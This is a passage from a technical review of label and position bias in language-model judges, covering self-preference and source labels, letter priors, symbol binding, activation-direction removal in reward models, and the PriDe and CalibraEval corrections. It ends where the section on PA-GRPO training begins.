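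All ten judges scored candidates labeled "your own" higher than candidates labeled "another language model". Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores under "your own" and lower scores under "another language model". Only the increase was reliable for Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only the decrease was reliable for GPT-5.5. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels.

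The label's effect varied by criterion. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals on ten-point scales, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

In Popov's second study, the text affected scores more than the label did. Under the neutral file name, Sol scored texts by its company's model 0.34 points above what their general quality and Sol's severity would predict. The corresponding figures were 0.55 points above for Argon and 0.28 below for Sonnet. Labeling those texts with the name of the company's model instead of a rival's added only 0.02 points for Sol, 0.16 for Argon and 0.02 for Sonnet, and Sonnet's increase could be due to chance. Popov's texts kept the writing style that Chae and colleagues had removed, which may explain why the two studies' results differ. A file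 name is also a weaker hint than a sentence telling the judge that the work is its own.

### Different labels for two summaries from one model

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models judge 1,000 pairs of summaries each. One language model wrote both summaries of each document, with the same meaning, but the prompt labelled candidate 1 as the work of an LLM and candidate 2 as the work of "TradML", a traditional machine-learning system. The researchers also tried placebo labels, which they describe as credible badges that carry no information. The table shows how often each judge preferred candidate 1 when it gave a direct verdict.

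| Judge | No labels | "LLM" and "TradML" | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 92% |

The published shift towards the favoured label, "LLM", ranges from 29 percentage points for Qwen to 51 for Gemma. Gemma's shift is only 46 points when calculated from the counts behind the table, so the largest shift is probably Zephyr's, at 49 points.

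Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding produced larger shifts, of 0.55 to 0.71. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that this longer prompt makes judges more susceptible to labels, but the two prompts had different baselines. Without labels, judges called 71% to 84% of the pairs a tie under the longer prompt and none under the direct one. A judge that starts by choosing candidate 1 half the time can't shift by more than about 0.5. With labels, candidate 1 won 66% to 92% of comparisons under the longer prompt and 75% to 100% under the direct one, and four of the five judges were less one-sided under the longer prompt.

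A third prompt almost eliminated the shift, reducing it to at most 0.01. The judge had to write notes on each summary, supported by quotations, before giving any preference. It could not change the notes and had to base its scores on them alone. The shift was small because the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie with or without labels. These ties were probably correct, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. A test on pairs that differ in quality would show whether the method also reduces the shift when the judge has to choose a winner.

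The results don't show that the judges preferred the label "LLM" itself. The researchers also swapped the two labels, which should have moved the verdicts towards candidate 2 if the judges preferred "LLM". According to one set of counts, candidate 1 still won 75% to 100% of the time. Another part of the paper contradicts those counts, reporting a shift of 21 to 25 points towards candidate 2. If the counts are correct, adding labels mainly made the judges choose candidate 1, whichever label it had.

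### What a neutral label shows

Swapping two informative labels measures only the difference between their effects. If a text scores higher as "human" than as "LLM", the judge may be rewarding the "human" label, penalising the "LLM" label, or both. A neutral-label control adds a version with an identifier that doesn't indicate the source, as a baseline.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. One of Popov's registered tests compared the three model names with the average of "Sergey" and "Document.md". Sonnet scored the model names 0.12 points higher, which Popov describes as a preference for LLM-labelled work over human-labelled work. But "Sergey" and the average model name both scored about 0.25 points above "Document.md", so the whole difference came from the low score of "Document.md", the neutral label. In the second study, which compared model names only with human names,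 Sonnet scored the model names 0.12 points lower.

Even a neutral label can affect a judge's choice. A judge may treat a missing author as a bad sign, or an unusual phrase may draw its attention. In the 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues, "generated by an unknown source" was the least favoured description. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 62% of the time when that answer was attributed to an "expert" and the other to an "unknown source", and 44% of the time when the descriptions were swapped. "Unknown" also ranked last in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of six judges. An evaluator who used "unknown" as the baseline would overstate how much the judges reward every other source.

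Placebo labels, which carried no information, shifted the verdicts of Gemma, Mistral and Zephyr almost as much as "LLM" and "TradML" did. The meaning of those words therefore accounts for at most eight points of the shift. Without the placebo comparison, the entire shift would have looked like a reaction to the source.

A prompt with no label is a different control from a prompt with another label, because it also lacks the words around the label. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, the labelled prompts had an extra sentence about where the selection came from, and Llama 4 Maverick's lower scores under both labels could be a reaction to that sentence. Comparing "your own" with "another language model" avoids this problem, since both prompts contain the sentence.

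The safest design includes a version with no label and several with neutral labels, such as "Document", "File" and a random string. The differences among the neutral versions show how much a judge reacts to uninformative wording, and the effect of an informative label should be larger than those differences to count. Giving every candidate the same neutral name is sensible in practice, but it cancels only the part of the name's effect that is the same for every text. The part that depends on context can still differ between texts.

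### Are meaningful labels stronger than arbitrary ones?

Not every judge reacts to information about the source. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models as reviewers of research papers. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.43 without author names, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with obscure ones, and Pixtral-Large's scores were equally stable. Popov cites a peer-review experiment by Marco Rospocher in which information about the authors did affect the scores. The evidence on human versus machine authorship is also mixed. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that both people and AI judges trust the same content more when its label names a human author. In *Label Over Logic?*, which used comments containing logical fallacies, source labels influenced people more than they influenced GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

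The effects of meaningful and arbitrary labels can be compared only roughly, because the tests used different judges and answers. In the 2026 study by Marioriyad and colleagues, swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" changed how often a judge chose the first answer by 6 to 45 percentage points, with the largest change for Gemma-3-27B on short stories. The judges almost never mentioned the source in their explanations. The name effects estimated earlier from the MT-Bench rename test were 46 percentage points for Claude-v1 and 1 point for GPT-4. An arbitrary name can therefore affect one judge as much as a meaningful label affects another.

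These figures for source labels can't be compared with the 8% to 37% of verdicts that the trained Llama judge changed when its letters changed, because they are net changes and that range counts every reversal. Scores out of 7 or 10 also can't be converted into verdicts without knowing how close the competing texts are.

None of these studies directly compared letters, meaningful names and neutral names. To do so, an evaluator would give one judge the same pairs with each type of label, swap only the labels, and measure the change in log-odds.

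## Why would a model prefer one label to another?

The letters "A" and "B" give a judge no reason to prefer one answer to another, though an expert's name may. Researchers have proposed three main causes for a preference between letters. The model may be more likely to write some letters than others, whatever they label. Its training data may have had more correct answers under some letters than under others. Or the model may favor an answer but have trouble connecting it to its letter. More than one of these causes can apply to the same model, and an uneven spread of correct answers in the training data could be what makes the model more likely to write certain letters.

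Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with the letters in alphabetical order, so it is often unclear whether the model prefers a letter or a position.

### Letters that are likely whatever they label

A model may give "A" and "B" different probabilities even when nothing distinguishes the options. Researchers call this starting preference a prior. One way to measure it is with null prompts, which contain no real question. Jeong et al. (2025) give models many of these prompts and use the replies to estimate each model's built-in preference for certain positions.

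If the preference comes from the letters themselves, replacing them should change it. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) describes such a test on a Qwen model that picks the best of several images. After the researchers replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to the order, the judge still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected from a judge with no preference. Unlike the replacement symbols that Ovcharov used on exam questions, these codes had no usual sequence, so the judge was much more likely to be favoring the position than the label.

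*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested whether models favor candidates because of their index numbers or their positions by reversing the numbers on long lists, including lists of 160 candidates. As the lists grew, models favored early candidates more strongly, even though the right answers had no such pattern. The results with reversed numbers suggested that the order of the candidates, not their numbers, was the main cause.

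A prior over labels therefore can't explain every case of selection bias, but it fits some models well, such as the small Llama 2 judge that favored "B" whether it appeared above or below "A".

### Uneven answer keys

A model that saw more right answers under "C" during training could learn to favour "C". *Maya a1* (2026) describes this risk for encoders, which score the options directly instead of writing a reply. Encoders can learn a shortcut based on position if the right answer appears more often in some positions than in others.

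The worked examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any training. Li and colleagues found that five examples from FLAN, a published collection of instructions and answers, made position bias worse in Qwen3-1.7B, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and DeepSeek-V3.2. They suggest that the examples' right answers may be unevenly spread over the letters. Nowak and colleagues showed with random-word questions that models copy such patterns. Repeating the FLAN test with right answers spread evenly over the letters would show how much of the bias comes from the uneven spread.

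There is less evidence that uneven answer keys in the training data cause lasting label preferences, and differences between models in the same family count against the simplest version of that explanation.

Random errors in a model's weights can also make its choices more lopsided. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) stored the weights of Qwen3-0.6B at four-bit precision, which introduces errors. The model's departure from an even spread of choices across A, B, C and D, where 0 is perfectly even, rose from 0.15 to 0.53. Random noise of the same strength gave 0.15 in one trial and 0.37 in another. The training data did not change, so a change in its answer key can't have caused these increases.

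But the damage also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 35% with four-bit weights and to between 33% and 39% with noise. It may have made the model worse at understanding the content and so exposed an existing label preference. That preference could still have come from the training data.

### Connecting an answer to its letter

Suppose a question asks what colour corn is, and option A is "yellow". The model has to work out that the answer is yellow and then match yellow to "A". In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), Robinson and Wingate call the ability to do this matching symbol binding. A judge needs it too, because otherwise it may prefer one answer but write the other answer's letter.

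Robinson and Wingate compared models by showing each question with its options in different orders. A model's score for a question was the share of orders in which it chose its most frequent answer, judged by content. If a model chooses "yellow" in 18 of 24 orders and other colours in the rest, its score is 0.75. Worked examples raised every model's score. Models trained on computer code did well, perhaps because code constantly uses symbols to refer to other things, as in numbered lists.

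This score does not isolate symbol binding. Even a model that binds perfectly may choose different content in different orders if it doesn't know the answer or favours the first slot. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024), Xue and colleagues distinguish errors a model makes because it doesn't know the answer from errors it makes when it knows the right content but still writes its preferred symbol. They attribute the second kind to weak binding.

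Weak binding between letters and candidates cannot by itself explain why a model prefers one letter. A judge that mixed up the letters at random would write "A" for "B" as often as "B" for "A". Its errors favor one letter only if something else, such as a prior over letters, determines which letter it writes when binding fails. In the log-odds model, weak binding makes the content term $m$ smaller, while a prior over letters contributes to the label effect $\lambda$.

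#### From content to letter inside the model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter. They traced the output to a small set of components, including attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. Some of the "correct letter" heads partly represented an option by its position in the list. When the researchers randomised the labels, this list position explained only part of the heads' behaviour.

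If a model identifies its answer as "the first item" and then writes the letter that usually goes with first items, it would show the layout effect described earlier. This explanation was only partial even for Chinchilla, so the printed letters must also matter in some other way.

Later research also separates choosing an answer from naming it. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe and colleagues describe stages in which a model selects an answer symbol, raises its probability and aligns it with the symbols in the prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats multiple-choice answering as a two-stage computation. A bias could enter at either stage, and a reader could not tell which from the written letter alone.

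### Removing an internal direction

In March 2026, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tried to remove such a preference from inside five reward models (*One Bias After Another*). A reward model gives answers numerical scores, which developers use to train other models. The researchers gave each model a question with options A to D and had it score replies such as "The answer is C", followed by the text of option C. They placed the correct answer under each letter in turn and measured how much accuracy varied.

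They then looked for a trace of the selected position in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. They averaged the activations for replies that selected a certain position and subtracted the average for the other replies. The result is a direction in the space of activations. After making the directions for A to D perpendicular to one another, they removed them:

$$h' = h - \sum_k (p_k \cdot h)\,p_k,$$

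where $h$ is the activation and each $p_k$ is a direction of length one. The model then calculates its score from $h'$. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the four placements, in percentage points, before and after the removal.

| Benchmark | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 27.7 → 4.3 | 10.8 → 7.9 | 7.6 → 7.7 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 17.2 → 16.0 |
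| MMLU | 15.0 → 7.7 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| PlausibleQA | 26.7 → 2.7 | 10.8 → 8.0 | 5.9 → 5.9 | 9.2 → 6.8 | 14.3 → 13.5 |
| BigBench | 19.8 → 10.9 | 6.1 → 7.5 | 3.8 → 3.8 | 2.4 → 2.2 | 6.1 → 6.9 |

The removal worked very well on DeBERTa, an older model with a strong preference for the last option. It helped two of the newer models modestly and the other two hardly at all. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Much of DeBERTa's preference seems to depend on a few simple directions. Either the preference takes a more complicated form in the other models, or the method found the wrong directions.

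Each letter always appeared in the same position, so a direction for "the answer is C" could represent the letter, the third position or both. Fein and colleagues also tested the models without letters, listing the options in a sentence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy still differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last.

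### Why a fixed preference matters most in close cases

A label preference, whatever its source, changes a written verdict only in close cases. If a judge has no slot or layout effect and always writes its more probable verdict, a label-only swap changes the winner only if $|\lambda| > |m|$.

For example, suppose a judge has $\lambda = 0.3$ and its content term $m$ varies across pairs in a bell curve centred on zero. If the standard deviation of $m$ is 4, swapping only the labels changes about 6% of verdicts. If it is 1, because the candidates are more alike, the swap changes about 24%.

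A model's preferred label can win by a small margin. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini what type of energy a radiator gives off and moved the right answer, heat, through all four positions. The model answered "A" every time, so it was right only once. In the other three cases, heat had a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, while the option under "A" had 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. In log-odds, "A" led by 0.24, 0.24 and 0.75. Reducing its advantage by slightly more than 0.24 would have corrected two of the three errors.

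*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in economic choices. Position affected the models' decisions mostly when they valued the two options nearly equally.

### How often answers change, and where they go

Ok and colleagues distinguish how often a label preference changes a model's answer from which letters it favors. They tested 41 released versions of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They asked each question several times, rotating the options so that every option appeared once under each letter.

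The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen content changes between rotations. With two candidates, it is simply one minus the consistency. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. Multiplying the two gives the pooled SD, a common measure of selection bias, which is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among all answers:

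$$\text{pooled SD} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}.$$

The formula is exact because a model that chooses the same content in every rotation of a question chooses each letter once. Such a question adds equally to every letter's total, so only questions where the chosen content changes can make the totals uneven.

Here are two invented judges, each of which compares 100 pairs in both orders:

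| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the chosen content changes | 10 | 40 |
| Of these, "A" both times | 10 | 25 |
| Of these, "B" both times | 0 | 15 |
| Flip rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Positional skew | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Pooled SD | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both judges write "A" in 55% of their verdicts, so the pooled SD is the same. Judge 1 rarely contradicts itself, but when it does, it always chooses "A". Judge 2 contradicts itself four times as often but favors "A" only slightly in those cases.

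The formula also gives a new result for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B judge that Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested on MT-Bench. With two candidates shown in both orders, RStd equals the pooled SD. The judge's RStd was 0.364 and its flip rate 0.748, so its positional skew was about 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5. On roughly 99% of the pairs where its choice changed, it must have written its favourite letter both times. Random noise would have split those pairs evenly between the two letters.

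#### What the two factors track

Across the models and benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Answers also changed more often when the model was less certain. If we randomly pick one question whose answer changed and one whose answer stayed the same, the first has the smaller gap between its two most probable options about 85% of the time. This is what we would expect from the argument about close cases.

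Positional skew tracked each model's prior over option symbols, and the answers that changed leaned toward the letters the prior favoured. The researchers estimated the prior from 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Dividing it out of the model's probabilities typically reduced the skew by about 36% but the flip rate by only 2%. Dividing out the same values assigned to the wrong letters increased the skew by about 34%. The reduction therefore depended on matching the values to the right letters, not just on adjusting the probabilities.

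This is good evidence that a fairly stable preference determines which label a model picks when it is uncertain. But "A" was always first, so the preference could be for the first position rather than the letter itself. Ok and colleagues also do not claim to have found the mechanism inside the models.

#### The range in which bias is visible

Khan and colleagues report that Tamba (July 2026) tested four models available through commercial services and could detect position bias only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model gives too few wrong answers for a pattern to appear. The strongest models all score above it on standard MMLU questions, so Tamba treats the lack of a signal there as a failure to measure bias, not as proof that none exists.

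A formula from Ok and colleagues caps the flip rate at $K(1-A)$, where $K$ is the number of options and $A$ the accuracy, because every question whose answer changes produces at least one wrong answer. At 95% accuracy, answers can change on at most 20% of four-option questions and 10% of two-candidate comparisons. An evaluator who tests a strong judge on easy pairs may therefore see almost no flips, even if the judge has a clear label preference on hard ones.

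The lower limit is less certain. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in models that check answers about videos, where only models below a certain level of ability drifted toward early letters. Most of the evidence for that threshold came from one weak model, Phi-3.5-Vision. Without it, the overall effect was not statistically significant, and the more capable models showed no trend.

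### Does the way of answering matter?

Researchers who infer a model's preference from its first-token probabilities may measure something that doesn't affect its verdict. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told four chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, then compared the most probable letter at the start of each reply with the answer the model wrote. The two often differed, because the models did not always begin with a letter. Gemma, for example, usually started with the word "Answer:".

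The researchers also shuffled the options while leaving the letters in place, and measured how much each model's answers varied. They used entropy, which is 0 if the model always chooses the same content and 2 if it chooses four options equally often.

| Model | First token and written answer differ | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
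| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

For the three models whose first tokens often disagreed with their written answers, the written answers were much steadier. Reading the second or third token instead helped only slightly. These models are old and small, but first-token probabilities may also be misleading for any judge that doesn't start its reply with the verdict. Ok and colleagues' main results also use first-token probabilities, so they may overstate how often some chat models would change a written answer.

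#### Direct and reasoned verdicts

Reasoning before the verdict can make a much larger difference. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran the untrained Llama-3.1-8B judge both ways under coupled swaps.

| Benchmark | Consistent, direct | Consistent, with reasoning | Right in both orders, direct | Right in both orders, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2% | 68.2% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| JudgeBench | 34.8% | 48.5% | 6.1% | 17.1% |
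| PreferenceBench | 22.6% | 61.3% | 22.1% | 58.1% |
| RewardBench | 31.5% | 76.2% | 26.2% | 54.8% |

The exact figures for reasoned verdicts are somewhat doubtful. On MT-Bench they imply an accuracy of 73.9% if every verdict named one of the two answers, but the paper reports 68.7%. Unreadable replies might explain the gap, but they could not explain why the judge was right in both orders so much more often, so the improvement is probably real. After the judge was trained for consistency, reasoning mattered much less on MT-Bench, raising its consistency from 85.5% to 88.0%.

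Reasoning doesn't always reduce bias. Judges in the earlier study of judgment distributions had fewer extreme reversals without it, and Didenko and colleagues list step-by-step prompts among the measures that fail to eliminate option bias. A secondhand summary, NeuronFeed's *Research shows AI reasoning models develop stronger position bias*, describes an experiment in which longer reasoning made position bias worse. When a small model based on DeepSeek-R1 continued its reasoning from later points, it shifted toward its preferred position in 32% of cases, up from 16%.

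The Llama results also don't show that reasoning weakened a preference for a letter. Reasoning may have helped the judge tell the answers apart, increasing $m$ while leaving $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ unchanged. Fewer verdicts would then change after a swap. Even if the biases did shrink, the slot effect could account for all of the reduction, because the coupled swap measures only their sum. An evaluator could separate these possibilities by running all four arrangements with both direct and reasoned verdicts and estimating log-odds from repeated verdicts, rather than relying on consistency alone.

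## Can the label effect be removed, and do verdicts improve?

Evaluators can remove much of the combined bias from labels and positions by judging every pair in both orders, estimating the bias and subtracting it, or training the judge to be consistent. None of these methods isolates the label effect. They usually make verdicts more consistent, but improve accuracy much less. Telling a judge to ignore labels is unreliable.

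### When a fixed label changes the result

Suppose two chatbots, Alpha and Beta, are equally good, and an evaluator always prints Alpha's answer first under the label "A". The judge's preferences for that letter and that slot add up to 0.4 in log-odds. Alpha's chance of winning each comparison is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4}} \approx 0.60.$$

Alpha should win about 500 of 1,000 comparisons but wins about 600. Running more comparisons only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong result. The bias can also reverse a ranking. If Alpha is slightly worse than Beta, with a content term of −0.2, it should win 45% of the time but wins 55%.

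Judging each pair twice, with the chatbots swapping both letter and slot the second time, corrects for the combined bias from the two. For example, if two chatbots are equally good and Alpha wins 60% of the time as "A" in the first slot and 40% as "B" in the second, its average is 50%. Swapping them together doesn't show how much of the bias came from the letter and how much from the slot.

Choosing the order at random and judging each pair once also balances the total, with half as many judgments. But each verdict is still biased, which matters if the evaluator uses verdicts individually, for example to select answers for training another model.

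Judging in both orders can produce conflicting verdicts, and Li, Chu and colleagues point out that discarding such pairs or calling them ties can lose information. In tests by Soumik, a position-swap strategy significantly worsened the results of three of five judges, including GPT-4o, on LLMBar, a set of adversarial comparisons. This may be because conflicting verdicts become ties, so a pair that the judge got right in one order no longer counts as correct.

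### PriDe: estimating the bias and dividing it out

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues designed PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation") to avoid running every question several times. It estimates the judge's prior over the labels from a few items and applies that estimate to the rest:

1. Take a small share of the items, such as 5%, and run each one several times, moving the contents so that every candidate appears once under every label. With two candidates, this is the coupled swap.
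2. For each of these items, average the logarithms of each letter's probabilities over the runs, then rescale the results so that they describe probabilities adding up to one. This is the item's prior.
3. Average the priors of these items.
4. Run each remaining item once, divide each letter's probability by its average prior and rescale again.

For example, a judge might give "A" a probability of 0.80 in the original order and 0.36 after the coupled swap, which correspond to odds of 4 and 0.5625. Averaging the log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.5625} = 1.5$, or a probability of 0.60. The content cancels because each candidate was "A" once.

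If the average prior for "A" is also 0.60, and the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.70 on a new pair, the corrected probability is

$$\frac{0.70/0.60}{0.70/0.60 + 0.30/0.40} \approx 0.61.$$

The verdict is still "A", but by a smaller margin. With two candidates, the correction changes the winner only if the observed probability of "A" lies between 0.50 and the prior. An observed 0.55 would become 0.45, changing the verdict from "A" to "B". On exam questions, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that the answers PriDe changed were mostly ones the model had given with low confidence.

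#### What the prior contains

PriDe estimates a prior over letters, but this prior also includes the slot effect. In the model used earlier, the log-odds of "A" are $m + \lambda + \sigma + \kappa$ in the original order and $-m + \lambda + \sigma - \kappa$ after the coupled swap, which average to $\lambda + \sigma$. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the prior combines the two biases, and say that PriDe can remove them together without distinguishing them.

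That is fine as long as "A" always stands above "B". If "B" is on top, the bias toward "A" is $\lambda - \sigma$, and the old prior no longer fits. PriDe would also fail to correct the judge described earlier, which favours "A" by 0.8 and disfavours the first slot by 0.8. The prior for that judge would be exactly even, so PriDe would change nothing, and swapping the letters would still change the verdicts.

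PriDe can be used without knowing the correct answers, and with two candidates a 5% sample adds 5% to the number of calls. In the original tests, the estimated prior was stable for samples of 2% to 20% of the items. A prior estimated on one group of subjects also worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe does need the probabilities of the letters, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues estimated for gpt-3.5-turbo by sampling 100 answers to each prompt.

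#### One prior for every pair

PriDe also assumes that the bias is about the same on every item. When this assumption fails, a judge can be inconsistent even after the correction lowers RStd. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues applied PriDe to Llama-3.1-8B as a judge. On JudgeBench, RStd fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points, but the corrected judge chose the same content in both orders on only 16.2% of pairs.

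These two figures imply that, among the pairs where the chosen content changed, the judge gave one letter both times on about 63% and the other letter both times on about 37%. The bias was strong on most pairs but did not always favour the same letter, so a single average prior cannot correct it.

### CalibraEval: learning a correction curve

PriDe always corrects by division. CalibraEval, which Li, Chu and colleagues designed for judges and published at the ACL conference in 2025, instead learns a curve $g$ that converts the observed probability of "A" into a corrected one. It starts from the four arrangements introduced earlier:

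| Symbol in CalibraEval | Upper answer | Lower answer | Name used here | Used to fit the curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_0$ | A: candidate 1 | B: candidate 2 | Original | Yes |
| $X_1$ | B: candidate 2 | A: candidate 1 | Order-only swap | Yes |
| $X_2$ | A: candidate 2 | B: candidate 1 | Coupled swap | Yes |
| $X_3$ | B: candidate 1 | A: candidate 2 | Label-only swap | No |

Let $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the observed probabilities of "A" in the first three arrangements. CalibraEval chooses the curve that minimises the sum of the following expression over all the sampled pairs:

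$$[g(s_0)+g(s_2)-1]^2 + [g(s_0)-g(s_1)]^2 - w\,[g(s_0)-g(s_2)]^2.$$

The $[g(s_0)+g(s_2)-1]^2$ term penalises a judge that changes its preference after the coupled swap. Candidate 1 is "A" in one prompt and candidate 2 is "A" in the other, so the two corrected probabilities of "A" should add up to one. In the PriDe example, the uncorrected probabilities were 0.80 and 0.36, which add up to 1.16. A curve that converted them to 0.73 and 0.27 would remove this penalty.

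The $[g(s_0)-g(s_1)]^2$ term penalises a change in candidate 1's probability after the order-only swap, when it should stay the same because the candidate keeps the letter "A". A curve that mapped every probability to 0.5 would satisfy both conditions but make the judge useless. The term weighted by $w$, which Li, Chu and colleagues set to 0.5, prevents this by rewarding a difference between $g(s_0)$ and $g(s_2)$.

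The curve must also preserve order, so a higher observed probability of "A" always gives a higher corrected one. To build it, CalibraEval sorts all the observed probabilities and assigns a positive step to each. It then adjusts the step sizes to minimise the expression and interpolates between the resulting points. Like PriDe, it doesn't need to know the correct answers.

Because the curve always rises, the judge picks "A" whenever the observed probability exceeds a threshold. PriDe does the same, with the prior as its threshold. The two methods can therefore pick different winners only if their thresholds differ, and neither can correct a bias whose direction changes from pair to pair.

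#### Results on six judges

Li, Chu and colleagues tested CalibraEval on RewardBench, MT-Bench and PreferenceBench. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks, with RStd in percentage points.

| Judge | RStd: uncorrected | RStd: PriDe | RStd: CalibraEval | Accuracy: uncorrected | Accuracy: PriDe | Accuracy: CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.60 | 7.83 | 5.04 | 72.10% | 73.47% | 74.24% |
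| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.10 | 12.01 | 6.58 | 70.03% | 70.46% | 71.20% |
| Qwen-14B | 13.62 | 9.28 | 4.70 | 69.81% | 70.98% | 72.26% |
| Qwen-72B | 4.10 | 3.78 | 2.21 | 86.21% | 86.25% | 86.67% |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 9.16 | 6.02 | 4.51 | 74.70% | 74.97% | 75.36% |
| GPT-4o | 3.49 | 3.60 | 2.87 | 87.35% | 87.32% | 87.44% |

On RewardBench, CalibraEval cut ChatGPT's imbalance between the letters, measured by RStd, by two thirds, from 16.79 to 5.51, but raised its accuracy only from 65.27% to 67.13%. GPT-4o had little bias to begin with, and its average accuracy rose by only 0.09 points. Li, Chu and colleagues give no margins of error, so a gain that small may well be chance.

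ChatGPT's errors became more evenly spread over the letters, but many of its verdicts still depended on the arrangement. On RewardBench, agreement between its verdicts under the different arrangements rose from 20 to 32 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

Li, Chu and colleagues repeated the test on RewardBench with the labels "A" and "B", "a" and "b", "Alice" and "Bob", and "X" and "Y". CalibraEval improved the consistency of both ChatGPT and Qwen-72B with every set, so the correction isn't specific to capital letters. The test doesn't show which labels the judges preferred, because CalibraEval fits a new curve to the combined label and slot bias of each set.

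#### What the ablation measures

To see what each part of their method contributes, Li, Chu and colleagues fitted one curve using only what they call swapping the ID tokens and another using only swapping the positions. On RewardBench, the first reduced ChatGPT's RStd from 16.79 to 10.32, and the second reduced it to 8.64. They say each swap helps more when the bias it targets is the more prevalent of the two.

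The equations do not support that interpretation. In both the ACL version and the 2024 preprint by Li, Chu and colleagues, the operation described as swapping the ID tokens is actually the coupled swap, $X_2$. The token objective therefore responds to $\lambda + \sigma$, and the position objective to $\sigma + \kappa$. Neither isolates the label effect, so the ablation cannot show how much of ChatGPT's bias came from the letters.

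The experiment did produce the necessary data, though. $X_1$ and $X_2$ keep the candidates in the same slots and swap only the letters. Half the difference between their log-odds for candidate 1 is $\lambda - \kappa$. Li, Chu and colleagues could have calculated the label effect itself if they had also run the fourth arrangement, which CalibraEval leaves out.

#### A weaker result in another test

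Zheng, Yuan and colleagues later tested both corrections on Llama-3.1-8B and found the opposite ranking. PriDe had a lower RStd than CalibraEval on all four judging benchmarks:

| Benchmark | RStd: uncorrected | RStd: PriDe | RStd: CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 36.4 | 7.8 | 18.6 |
| JudgeBench | 21.6 | 10.7 | 26.3 |
| PreferenceBench | 38.6 | 5.1 | 26.0 |
| RewardBench | 33.1 | 2.9 | 29.4 |

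The uncorrected judge was also much more biased here, with an RStd of 33.1 on RewardBench, compared with 17.9 in the tests by Li, Chu and colleagues. The real gap may be wider, because their appendix defines RStd with $n-1$ instead of $n$, which would make their figures about 41% larger with two labels. The prompts were probably an important reason for the gap.

CalibraEval may have done worse because Zheng, Yuan and colleagues fitted its curve to a small sample, while Li, Chu and colleagues used the whole test set, without using the correct answers. However, Li, Chu and colleagues report that 10% of the data gave over 85% of the improvement for ChatGPT. An evaluator shouldn't assume that either correction will work equally well with a new prompt.

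Fitting the curve to every pair also takes three calls per pair, one more than judging each pair in both orders. Li, Chu and colleagues did not compare CalibraEval with that simpler method.

### PA-GRPO: training a judge to agree with itself

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained the judge using PA-GRPO, which extends a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, a model writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely.

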